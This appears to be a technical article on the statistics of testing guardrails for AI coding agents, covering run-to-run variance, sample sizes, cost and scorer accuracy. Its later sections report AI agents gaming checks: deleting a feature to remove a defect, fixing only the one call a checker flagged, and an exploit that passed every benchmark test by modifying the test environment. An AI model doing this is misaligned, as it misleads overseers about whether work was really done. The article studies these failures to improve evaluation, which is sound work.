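The shop's five passes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points rather than 1.3 because they repeated the same tasks. The larger figure comes from the coin-flip formula, which treats every task as a coin with the same chance of landing on "defect". For independent runs on a fixed set of n tasks,

variance of the defect rate in one pass = (p(1 − p) − V) / n

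where p is the average probability of a defect and V is the variance of that probability from task to task. If every task carries the same risk, V is zero and the coin-flip formula applies. If every task either always passes or always fails, V equals p(1 − p) and every pass gives the same total.

Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. The table compares two combinations from Bjarnason and colleagues with the coin-flip formula. Devstral-2 is a larger model trained specifically for coding.

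| | Devstral-2 in nano-agent | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of tasks solved | 63.5% | 34.4% |
| Standard deviation expected from coin flips | 2.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Measured standard deviation | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Tasks solved in all of five attempts | 49.1% | 15.5% |
| Tasks solved in none of five attempts | 23.8% | 47.1% |

Devstral-2 had the same outcome in all five attempts on 73% of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 63.5% on every task, that share would have been about 11%. The pattern is similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where only about a third of agent-task pairs have both successes and failures, according to *Evaluating More with Less* (2026).

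The measured spread was below the coin-flip figure in all twelve combinations, but Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym came close at temperature 0, with 1.8 points compared with 1.9. This may be chance, or the runs may not have been fully independent. For example, a server problem that affects a whole pass makes failures occur together and widens the spread.

Some tasks always pass because almost any sensible approach works, and others always fail because they are too hard for the model. Flawed tasks can also give the same result every time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 731 tasks of another coding benchmark and found 141 whose main defect was a test for something not in the instructions. An agent can follow such instructions correctly and still fail every time. Another task had tests so weak that a function that always returned "false" passed them.

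The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, or V divided by p(1 − p). In the shop's five passes, the number of defective patches had a variance of 17, against 45 for coin flips, so the intraclass correlation is 1 − 17/45, or about 0.6. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports it for questions that require search and reasoning rather than coding, mostly with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, it ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest.

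For detecting a small effect, the standard deviation of an agent's score matters more than its intraclass correlation, and a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean a small standard deviation. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-5's intraclass correlation was 0.629, twice GPT-4o's. Yet the published figures imply that the score from a single pass over the 26 questions has a standard deviation of about 6 points for GPT-5 and 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, which left little room for its results to vary.

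*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes a broader method, *generalizability theory*, which separately estimates how much of the variation comes from tasks, harnesses, other conditions, and the interactions among them. Pairing results by task does not remove an interaction. If the shop's hook helps on database tasks but hinders the agent on others, the measured effect depends on which tasks the team picked, and rerunning the same tasks won't reveal this.

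The total can also stay stable while many individual task results change. In six passes with GPT-4, *SWE-agent* (2024) solved an average of 17.94% of a smaller SWE-bench set, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Yet its success rates for one and two attempts imply that any two passes disagreed on about 12% of the tasks. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of questions about a chemistry simulator, 59% of the items flipped between reruns in one case where the total's standard deviation was 5.5 points.

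In the shop's own paired comparison, 35 of the 500 tasks had different outcomes with guards on and guards off. For independent runs, the expected number of differences between two identical passes is twice the variance of the count, or 34, so the shop would expect about as many differences without changing the guards.

If the intraclass correlation were 0.6 on the harder set of 1,000 tasks, each pass would have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference between two identical passes would then have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, almost twice the hook's true effect of 0.6 points.

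### Do stronger models vary less?

None of the models in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved more than 64% of the tasks on average. Models of late 2026 do far better on comparable work. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept after their review, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Scores this close to 100% cannot vary much. If runs are independent, the coin-flip formula limits the standard deviation of the score for one pass through the tasks to 0.3 percentage points for Opus 5 and 0.7 for Astra. Astra solved 90.2% of a subset of 51 hard tasks, where its limit is about 4 points.

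These limits are calculated, and there is less direct evidence on current models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found their wide spread with open-weight models from 2026. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code through its tasks three times. The largest standard deviation was 6.5 points, for the pass rate on easy tasks. On hard tasks, where the agent rarely found a workable solution, the standard deviation for the share of workable solutions was only 1.7 points. Three runs give a rough estimate, but the pattern fits the formula, since the noise is largest on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A newer model can have more tasks with such mixed results. On a second set of questions, Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of eight models and the lowest intraclass correlation.

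Even if a better model reduces the noise, it may shrink the effect of the guards faster. Suppose a new model cuts the defect rate on the shop's harder tasks from 20% to 5%, and the hook still prevents 3% of the defects that would otherwise occur. The hook's effect falls from 0.6 percentage points to 0.15, while the coin-flip standard deviation for 1,000 runs falls only from 1.3 points to 0.7. Relative to the noise, the effect is then less than half as large.

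## How many runs does a test need?

The shop's hook has a true effect of 0.6 points, but the difference between two identical passes over its 1,000 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. More runs reduce that noise slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Before starting a test, a team can calculate how many runs it will need. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard methods for language model evaluations, adapting formulas that other sciences have long used to plan experiments.

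### When each arm has its own tasks

The simplest design draws separate tasks at random for each arm and runs each task once. If p₁ is the defect rate without guards and p₂ the rate with them, the number of runs per arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05.

The factor 7.85 is roughly 2.8 squared. An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments would miss significance, because estimates fall both above and below the true effect. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, 80% of experiments reach significance. The rest of the formula gives the number of runs needed for the true effect to equal 2.8 standard errors.

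From a defect rate of 20%, as on the shop's harder tasks, the formula gives these numbers.

| Fall in the defect rate | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 900 |
| 2 points | 6,000 |
| 1 point | 25,000 |
| 0.6 points (the hook) | 69,000 |
| 0.3 points (the hook and its text in the rules file) | 278,000 |

The formula divides by the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. The rules-file text causes three extra defects per 1,000 runs, which would therefore add more than 200,000 runs per arm to the test.

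A test needs fewer runs when the defect rate is lower, if the effect in percentage points stays the same. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% takes 13,500 runs per arm, about half as many as detecting a fall from 20% to 19%. But a better model may shrink the effect as well. In the earlier example, where the shop's defect rate fell to 5% and the hook's effect fell to 0.15 points, the test would need about 327,000 runs per arm, almost five times as many as before.

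### When both arms repeat a fixed set of tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of full passes rather than single runs. Their formula is

passes per arm = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation of one pass / effect)²

The table applies it to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations across their twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature. The numbers in brackets are runs per arm, at 500 tasks per pass.

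| Effect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes (4,000) | 36 passes (18,000) | 51 passes (25,500) |
| 2 points | 2 passes (1,000) | 9 passes (4,500) | 13 passes (6,500) |
| 5 points | 1 pass (500) | 2 passes (1,000) | 3 passes (1,500) |

The last column nearly matches the numbers for separate tasks because the defect rate across 500 independent runs, each with a 20% chance of a defect, also has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The other columns show fewer runs because the task set is fixed, so neither arm can get harder tasks by chance. For the shop, whose harder set has an intraclass correlation of 0.6, fixing the tasks removes 60% of the variance. Detecting the hook's effect then takes 28 passes over the 1,000 tasks in each arm, or 28,000 runs instead of 69,000.

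In return, the answer holds only for those tasks, and further passes can't show how the guards would do on others.

The smallest entries in the table also need care, because the formula assumes the standard deviation is known. If a team makes two passes per arm and estimates the standard deviation from those four passes, an effect must reach 4.3 standard errors, rather than 1.96, to be significant. Another common method, the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data. Jarmak cites reinforcement learning experiments by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer in which, with fewer than ten runs, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

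Stricter statistical standards require more passes. In the calculations of Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 1-point effect at a significance threshold of 0.01 takes 53 passes per arm instead of 36. For a 2-point effect, raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the number from 9 to 15.

### Pairing the arms task by task

A team can get the same saving with new tasks if both arms run once on each of them. The difference between the arms on a task is −1, 0 or +1, and only a flip gives anything other than 0. For a small effect, the variance of these differences is close to the share of tasks that flip, so

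number of tasks ≈ 7.85 × flip share / effect²

Two identical passes over the shop's harder set should disagree on about 13% of tasks, which is twice the average variance among reruns of a task. The table below shows how many runs per arm the test needs at that rate of disagreement. Both columns use the same unit because each paired task takes one run per arm.

| Effect | Separate tasks | Paired tasks |
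|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 900 | 410 |
| 2 points | 6,000 | 2,600 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 10,200 |
| 0.6 points | 69,000 | 28,300 |
| 0.3 points | 278,000 | 113,000 |

For the hook, testing 28,300 paired tasks takes about as many runs as 28 passes over the fixed 1,000, and the result also applies to the whole kind of work the tasks came from. But 28,300 different tasks are hard to find. The shop's agent does 100 a week, so the team would need more than five years of past work.

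The usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the flips. If the guards have no effect, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, like a fair coin. In the shop's first comparison, on 500 easier tasks, 20 flips favoured the guards and 15 went against them. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven half the time. With 35 flips, a significant result in the guards' favour would have required a split of at least 24 to 11, which is a measured effect of 2.6 points.

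Solving the same formula for the effect gives the minimum detectable effect of that comparison. With 500 tasks and a flip share of 7%, it is 3.3 percentage points, or a third of the defects if the defect rate is 10%. The test could have detected a very good guard set, but it had little chance of detecting one that removes a tenth of the defects.

Pairing helps only when the two arms tend to do well and badly on the same tasks. In Miller's terms, it reduces the variance of the difference between the arms' task-level scores by twice their covariance, which measures how much the scores rise and fall together. Two arms with the same model and nearly the same harness should have closely correlated scores, so pairing suits a test of guards.

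### More tasks or more repeats?

Few teams have thousands of suitable tasks, so they repeat the ones they have. Suppose there are N tasks and the agent runs each one m times in each arm. The variance of the measured effect is then

Var = σ_effect²/N + 2σ_within²/(N·m)

Here σ_within² is the average variance among reruns of one task, and σ_effect is the standard deviation of the guard's true effect from task to task, which is zero only if the guard helps equally on every task. Miller's sample-size formula has the same two parts and allows a different number of repeats in each arm. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the square root of this variance.

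Rerunning the same tasks reduces only the second term. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, σ_effect is 0.10 and σ_within² is 0.08. The table compares rerunning those 100 tasks with using the same number of runs on new tasks.

| Runs per arm | 100 tasks, repeated | A new task for every run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.6 points | 11.6 points |
| 500 | 5.7 points (5 repeats) | 5.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.5 points (10 repeats) | 3.7 points |
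| 5,000 | 3.2 points (50 repeats) | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 2.8 points | 0 |

With 100 tasks, the minimum detectable effect never falls below 2.8 points, however often the team repeats them. At 5 repeats it is twice that, so more repeats would still help a lot. At 16 repeats, the choice of tasks and the variation between repeated runs contribute equally to the uncertainty, and beyond that most of it comes from the choice of tasks.

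In one of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, and raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The limit for those questions is 6.6 points, so ten times the runs gets most of the way there. (Miller takes the variance of the effect to be 1/9, but the correlation of 0.5 behind that number should give 1/12. With 1/12, the fall is from 12.9 to 6.8 points.)

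The shop's hook has such a limit too. Suppose the six defects it prevents per 1,000 runs come from six tasks where the agent always makes the mistake without the hook and never with it. Then σ_effect is 0.077, and even with unlimited repeats of 1,000 tasks, the minimum detectable effect is 0.7 points, just above the true effect of 0.6 points. Another 1,000 tasks might easily contain three such tasks, or ten, so the team would know the hook's exact effect on the tasks it tested but would still be unsure of the effect on future work.

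Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this problem. Miller describes a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always picks its more likely answer, so it is always right on questions where its chance was above 50% and always wrong where it was below. This removes the variation between reruns but triples the variance between questions, and repeating the runs can't reduce that variance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' results still vary between reruns even at temperature 0.

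### Why repeats do not count as independent runs

A test with 8 tasks and 3 repeats has 24 runs in each arm, but these are not 24 independent results, because runs of the same task are related. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result* (Kwon, 2026) shows how treating them as independent can mislead. The study tested an AI code reviewer, which could serve as a guard, on eight pieces of code with planted defects. One version of the reviewer read the code once and another read it twice, and each version reviewed every piece three times. The two-pass version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for the single-pass version.

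If all 24 runs are independent, the p-value is 0.017. But repeated runs of the same case mostly gave the same result. The study tested four versions of the reviewer on eight cases, three times each. In 21 of the 32 combinations of version and case, the reviewer found the defect either all three times or never. A second or third run of such a combination adds almost no information.

Counted by case, the two-pass version did better in five, the single pass in none, and three were ties. If the second pass made no difference, each of the five would be equally likely to favour either version. The probability that all five would favour the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so the result is not significant. Kwon reports both p-values and doesn't claim that the versions differ.

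At least six cases would have to agree for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Running the same eight cases more times might break a tie, but the reliable fix is to add cases. Kwon calculates that, if the better version never loses, 80% power requires 12 cases when it wins 60% of them and 25 when it wins 30%.

The study's records also show that much of the gap came from chance. Three versions of the reviewer received identical prompts for their first pass, but that pass found the defect in 14, 15 and 20 of 24 runs. The version that started with 20 finds reached 22 after its second pass, so six of its eight extra finds came from the first pass.

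The usual way to avoid this mistake is to average the repeats and count each task once. Jarmak did this in the comparison where an early lead disappeared with repeated runs, so three repeats of five tasks gave five observations, not fifteen. The test statistic was 2.41, below the 2.78 required for significance with five observations. With fifteen observations, the threshold would have been 2.14.

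The mistake gets worse with more repeats. In the example with 100 tasks, 50 repeats give 5,000 pairs of runs. Treating these pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points, but the true value is 1.1. A team that made this mistake would find a significant effect about 32% of the time even if its guards had no average effect.

Tasks can also depend on each other. Miller measured this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Tasks in a coding test may similarly share a repository or a module, so a guard that helps on one may also help on the others. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard error, so tripling the standard error would mean nine times as many runs.

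### Testing several guards at once

If a team tests twelve useless guards separately at the usual threshold, it has a 46% chance of finding at least one significant effect. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, but each test then needs 75% more runs to keep its power. Kwon's study made four comparisons, and correcting for that alone would have raised the smallest p-value from 0.017 to 0.068.

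Published rankings of models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that implements Miller's methods and applies it to a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A single test of the whole guard set avoids this correction but does not show which guard had an effect.

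### What small tests do to the effects they find

A small test will usually miss a small effect, and will exaggerate the effect when it does find one. Suppose guardrails lower the defect rate by 1 point and the standard error is 2 points, as it would be with about 800 separate tasks per arm at a 20% defect rate. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, so every significant estimate is at least 3.9 points in size, almost four times the true effect.

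Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe this problem with an *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. In this example the ratio is 4.8. About 8% of such tests reach significance, and roughly one in eleven of those has the wrong sign, which makes the guards appear to add defects. The ratio is 1.12 at 80% power, and exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power falls below about 50%.

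Gelman and Carlin's example is a survey of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters (p = 0.015). From other research on births, they expected a true difference well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a statistically significant result from that survey would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. The sample was far too small for an effect of that size, though it was not small by the standards of the field.

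If the shop ran each arm once over the 1,000 tasks, the hook's effect would have about an 8% chance of reaching significance. Significant estimates would average 2.7 points, 4.5 times the true effect. If many teams ran this test and published only their significant results, readers would see guards that each seemed to remove more than a tenth of all defects.

A significant result can be credible even if the test had few runs. Sharma and colleagues used only about 145 runs in each arm to test a hook meant to prevent the use of outdated packages, but its effect on that mistake is more than six standard errors from zero. A significant result is likely to exaggerate the effect when the plausible effect is small compared with the standard error, as it is for the defect rate over a whole mix of tasks.

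### Where the inputs come from

All these formulas need an effect size, and a team shouldn't take it from an earlier small test, which may have overestimated it. A team that had measured an effect of 4.8 points would calculate that it needs about 1,000 runs per arm to confirm the result. If the true effect were 1 point, it would need 25,000 runs per arm, and the test with 1,000 would have a power of about 9%. Failing to confirm the effect would then be weak evidence against it.

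Jarmak advises using the smallest effect that would change a decision, and writing it down before seeing any results. For guards, the size of that effect depends on how much they slow a run. A hook that adds no noticeable delay may be worth keeping for an effect of half a point, while a check that doubles the length of every run would need a much larger one.

A pilot can provide an estimate of the variance. Jarmak cites Colas and colleagues' recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs, which would mean 20 full passes in a test like the shop's. A standard deviation estimated from 20 passes is still uncertain by about 16%, so the number of runs calculated from it may be off by a third. The pilot also has to run each task several times in both arms to separate σ_within from σ_effect.

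Some researchers calculate the power of a finished test from the observed effect, but Jarmak points out that this largely restates the p-value. The minimum detectable effect is more useful because it shows which effects the test could have missed.

### What the runs would cost

Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 runs, or about 426,000 tokens per run. At an assumed average price of $2.35 per million tokens, each run would cost about $1. Prices vary a lot, and shorter tasks cost less. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed past failures in 30 runs, which cost about 12 cents each.

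At $1 per run, detecting a 5-point effect costs about $1,800 with separate tasks or $820 with paired ones, counting both arms. For a 1-point effect, the costs rise to about $50,000 and $20,000, and for the hook's 0.6-point effect, to $138,000 and $57,000. Even at 12 cents per run, the paired test of the hook would cost about $7,000.

The shop's agent does about 5,200 tasks a year, so the hook prevents roughly 31 defective runs a year. The paired test would pay for itself within a year only if each of those runs cost the shop more than about $1,800. Since the hook takes only an hour to write, paying for the test to find out whether it works would not make sense.

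These prices cover only the agent's work. A person or an automated system also has to decide whether each delivered patch contains a defect. The paired test of the hook produces almost 57,000 patches. If each review takes ten minutes, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to review them all.

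## Can defects be counted accurately enough?

The sample sizes above assume that we know which patches contain a defect. Reading tens of thousands of patches by hand is impractical, so most teams will use software for most of the scoring. Any scorer, human or automatic, will miss some defective runs and wrongly flag some clean ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of defective runs it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean runs it passes. A scorer with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 misses 30% of the defective runs and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

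### Hidden tests

Most experiments on coding agents score a patch with tests that the agent doesn't see. On SWE-bench Verified, the developers who originally fixed each issue wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can pass a faulty patch or fail a correct one.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for faulty patches that pass a benchmark's tests. One task changes how Django hands a database password to another program, which accepts only strings. The original test tried only a password that was already a string, so 25 patches without the necessary conversion passed. Yu and colleagues added tests for cases like this across the benchmark, which rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the stronger tests are right, that agent failed 37.8% of the tasks, and the original tests had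 a sensitivity of only 56%, because they caught failures on 21.2% of the tasks.

The true sensitivity may be higher, because added tests can be wrong too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to correct or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference solution. Wu and colleagues also describe PatchDiff, an audit that ran all of the developers' existing tests instead of a selection. It found that 68 of the 877 patches that had passed, or 8%, were faulty.

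OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. For example, one task is to show type hints in the diagrams drawn by pylint, a Python code checker. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, one task is based on a change that fixed three issues in sympy, a mathematics library. Its description covers only one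 of the issues, but its tests check all three.

OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, which is 16% of the 500 even if the other 362 have no faults. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated a lower rate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated to an error rate of 5 to 10% for the benchmark. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

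OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an estimate by Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark, that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If these are shares of the wrong and the correct patches respectively, the tests detect defects with a sensitivity of about 0.92 and a specificity of 0.76. The estimate relies on a model's judgement of which patches were correct, and Datacurve has an interest in the result.

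A team that tests guards on its own past work may have no hidden tests and may ask an agent to write them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, checked agent-written tests against large pools of patches. With the best setup, the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix for 59% of tasks. They did this and also sorted every other patch correctly for only 9% of tasks. It is also easy to mistake a scoring program's faults for the agent's. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 faults in its own scoring programs, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

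### Static checkers and model judges

Static checkers examine code without running it. They cost little to run and are consistent, but find only what someone has written a rule for. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in pull requests (proposed code changes) to open-source projects. Most broke a rule specific to the project. Nine free tools with standard settings found 8 of the 31 defects, or 26%. None raised a false alarm on the changed lines of five correct pull requests. In Dhuri's test of a rules file, however, all 31 alarms were false.

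A model that reads the patch can detect defects that no rule describes. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model judge chose among three patches, written by three different models, for each SWE-bench Verified task. Its choices passed the hidden tests on 78.2% of tasks. Random choice would have passed on 76.1% and perfect choice on 84.4%, so the judge achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random choice. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer model might do better.

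Models can also write a checking program for each task instead of giving a verdict directly. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) compared eight harnesses for writing these programs. On SWE-bench Verified, the best harness scored 0.72 for agreement with the official verdicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the patches were easy to judge, such as an empty patch or the reference patch with one line missing. When the programs were wrong, they had usually rejected a correct solution.

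### Human readers and bug reports

Developers often disagree when they judge the same patch. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, and each patch received five independent judgements. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62%. If every patch had one right answer and the developers erred independently and equally often, this rate of agreement would mean that each was wrong about 9% of the time. But some patches may not have one right answer. In the PatchDiff audit, reviewers read 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

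For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. METR estimates that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, after allowing for noise in their decisions. That noise was considerable, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. Many of their objections to the agents' patches concerned code quality, so a rejected patch does not necessarily contain a defect.

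Later bug reports and reverts (changes that developers undo) need no extra reviewing, and they pick out defects that mattered to someone. They miss defects that nobody has run into yet, and they include some false alarms, since developers sometimes revert a sound change because plans changed. The number of reports also depends on how hard people look, as it did in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger.

### How scoring errors shrink the effect

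If the true defect rate is p, a scorer flags two groups of runs: the defective ones that it catches and the clean ones that it wrongly reports. Together they make up

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

which rearranges to

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

If the scorer is equally accurate in both arms, the first term is the same in each and disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other. That leaves

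observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

For the shop, suppose the sensitivity is 0.70 and the specificity is 0.95. The multiplier is then 0.65, so the hook's effect shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.39. The observed defect rate without the hook is 18% instead of 20%. With these numbers, the earlier formula for separate tasks requires about 151,000 runs per arm, up from about 69,000.

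| Scorer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed effect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 points | 69,000 |
| The shop's scorer | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.39 points | 151,000 |
| Only misses defects | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.39 points | 115,000 |
| Only raises false alarms | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.39 points | 258,000 |
| Bug reports that reveal 30% of defective runs | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.18 points | 269,000 |

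False alarms add more noise than misses here because clean runs outnumber defective ones four to one, so the same error rate mislabels more runs. A team that knows both error rates can divide the observed difference by 0.65 to estimate the true one. The correction also divides the standard error by 0.65, so it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

Pairing the arms by task helps less when the scorer is unreliable. If its errors are random, each can create a false flip, and the shop's paired test would need about 110,000 tasks instead of 28,300. Errors that depend only on the task do less harm. A test like pylint's that rejects nearly every solution gives the same result in both arms, so it hides any real effect on that task but creates few false flips. If all the errors were like this, the paired test would need about 44,000 tasks.

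### When the errors differ between arms

A guard can change how often the scorer is wrong. Suppose a guard prevents no defects but makes them slightly harder to spot, and the scorer's sensitivity falls from 0.70 without the guard to 0.67 with it. At a true defect rate of 20%, the observed rate falls by 0.6 points, which is as large as the hook's real effect. A rise in specificity from 0.95 to 0.9575 would lower the observed rate by the same amount. More runs would make this false effect look more certain.

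The error can also make the guards look worse than they are. If the shop's rules file told agents not to add new functions, fewer of them would write the function that pylint's tests require, and the guards would appear to cause defects.

The worst case is using a guard's own check to score the runs. Suppose the shop does this with its compile and test check, which has the accuracy assumed above. Without guards, the check flags 140 of the 200 defective runs and 40 of the 800 clean ones, or 18% of all 1,000 runs. With the check installed as a guard, the agent has to pass it before finishing, so the observed defect rate falls from 18% to zero however the agent gets its code to pass. The true defect rate would fall by 14 percentage points if the agent properly repaired all 140 defects, and would not change if it only altered the code enough to get past the check.

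This happened in Wynter's experiment, which gave agents the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker. In one pull request, four calls to a function lacked a newly required argument, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected only that call. The checker then had nothing left to report, so by its verdict these runs would have counted as successes, although three calls were still broken. Without the checker, Haiku repaired all four calls in every run.

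### Removing the defect by removing the feature

Wynter's main result concerns another way to get a clean score. Each pull request added a small feature, and 25 contained planted defects. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times with only instructions to review the change and fix any problems, and five times with the checker's findings. A separate scorer recorded whether the defect was gone and whether the files the pull request had added were still there.

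Working alone, the agents often deleted the new file that contained the defect, which removed the feature too. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest model, did this in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 31 and Haiku in 13. The defect was gone in 80% of Fable's runs, but Fable repaired the code in only 45% of its runs. Sonnet's repair rate was about the same, even though the defect was gone in only 72% of its runs.

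CodeAssure also has a check that tells the agent when it has removed a file the pull request added. Wynter ran the experiment with this check on and off while the checker's other findings stayed the same. A repair counts in the table only if the code also compiles and keeps the feature.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature removed, check off | 19 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 17 of 125 |
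| Feature removed, check on | 7 of 125 | 2 of 125 | 0 of 125 |
| Defect gone, off → on | 86% → 91% | 97% → 96% | 100% → 100% |
| Repaired, off → on | 54% → 69% | 70% → 90% | 85% → 93% |

The deletion check raised the repair rate by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet (before rounding), while the share of defects gone barely changed. A team that counted only remaining defects would have concluded that the check had almost no effect. Fable's gain of 8 points was not significant, partly because some of its rewrites did not compile.

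The first version of this more careful scoring relied only on reading the code, which left gaps. When Wynter later built and inspected 851 apparent repairs, 75 failed: 50 did not compile, 21 kept the feature's file but removed its behaviour, and 4 were empty stand-ins.

Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and the same team wrote the scorer. The scorer and the checker agreed on 94.8% of runs, but no blinded reviewer audited the patches. The planted defects also made deletion unusually easy, since most were in new files that nothing else needed. Deletion could therefore be much rarer in ordinary work, but the shop's hook lowers the defect rate by only 0.6 percentage points. A guard would produce the same reduction if it led agents to drop the feature in just 6 more of every 1,000 runs, provided all 6 would otherwise have delivered a defect.

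### Choosing and checking the scorer

The defect rate needs the number of finished tasks beside it, and a run that deletes the feature should count as unfinished.

The scoring tests should be separate from any check that a guard uses and inaccessible to the agent. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any task, because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent's patch could modify.

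A team should hide each patch's arm from human readers and model judges. Removing the label may not be enough, since a guard can leave traces in the patch, such as a comment that quotes one of its rules. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches before the maintainers saw them, and a team could clean the patches from both arms in the same way.

A team can also test its scorer on cases with known answers. In the study of an AI code reviewer discussed earlier, Kwon found that the original hand-scoring had counted claims in four runs whose output was empty. The rebuilt scorer then judged 12 invented claims about defects and 12 true ones, rejecting all of the invented claims and keeping 11 of the true ones. With only 12 invented claims in the test, the share it rejects overall could still be as low as 75%.

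Known cases can expose a bad scorer, but they are a poor way to find a small difference in accuracy between the arms. A fall in sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.67 could be mistaken for the hook's whole effect, and to detect it the shop would need about 3,800 defective patches from each arm. At a defect rate of 20%, it would have to read nearly 19,000 patches per arm. Hiding the arm from the scorer and keeping the scorer separate from the guards take far less work.

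## What have experiments on guards found?

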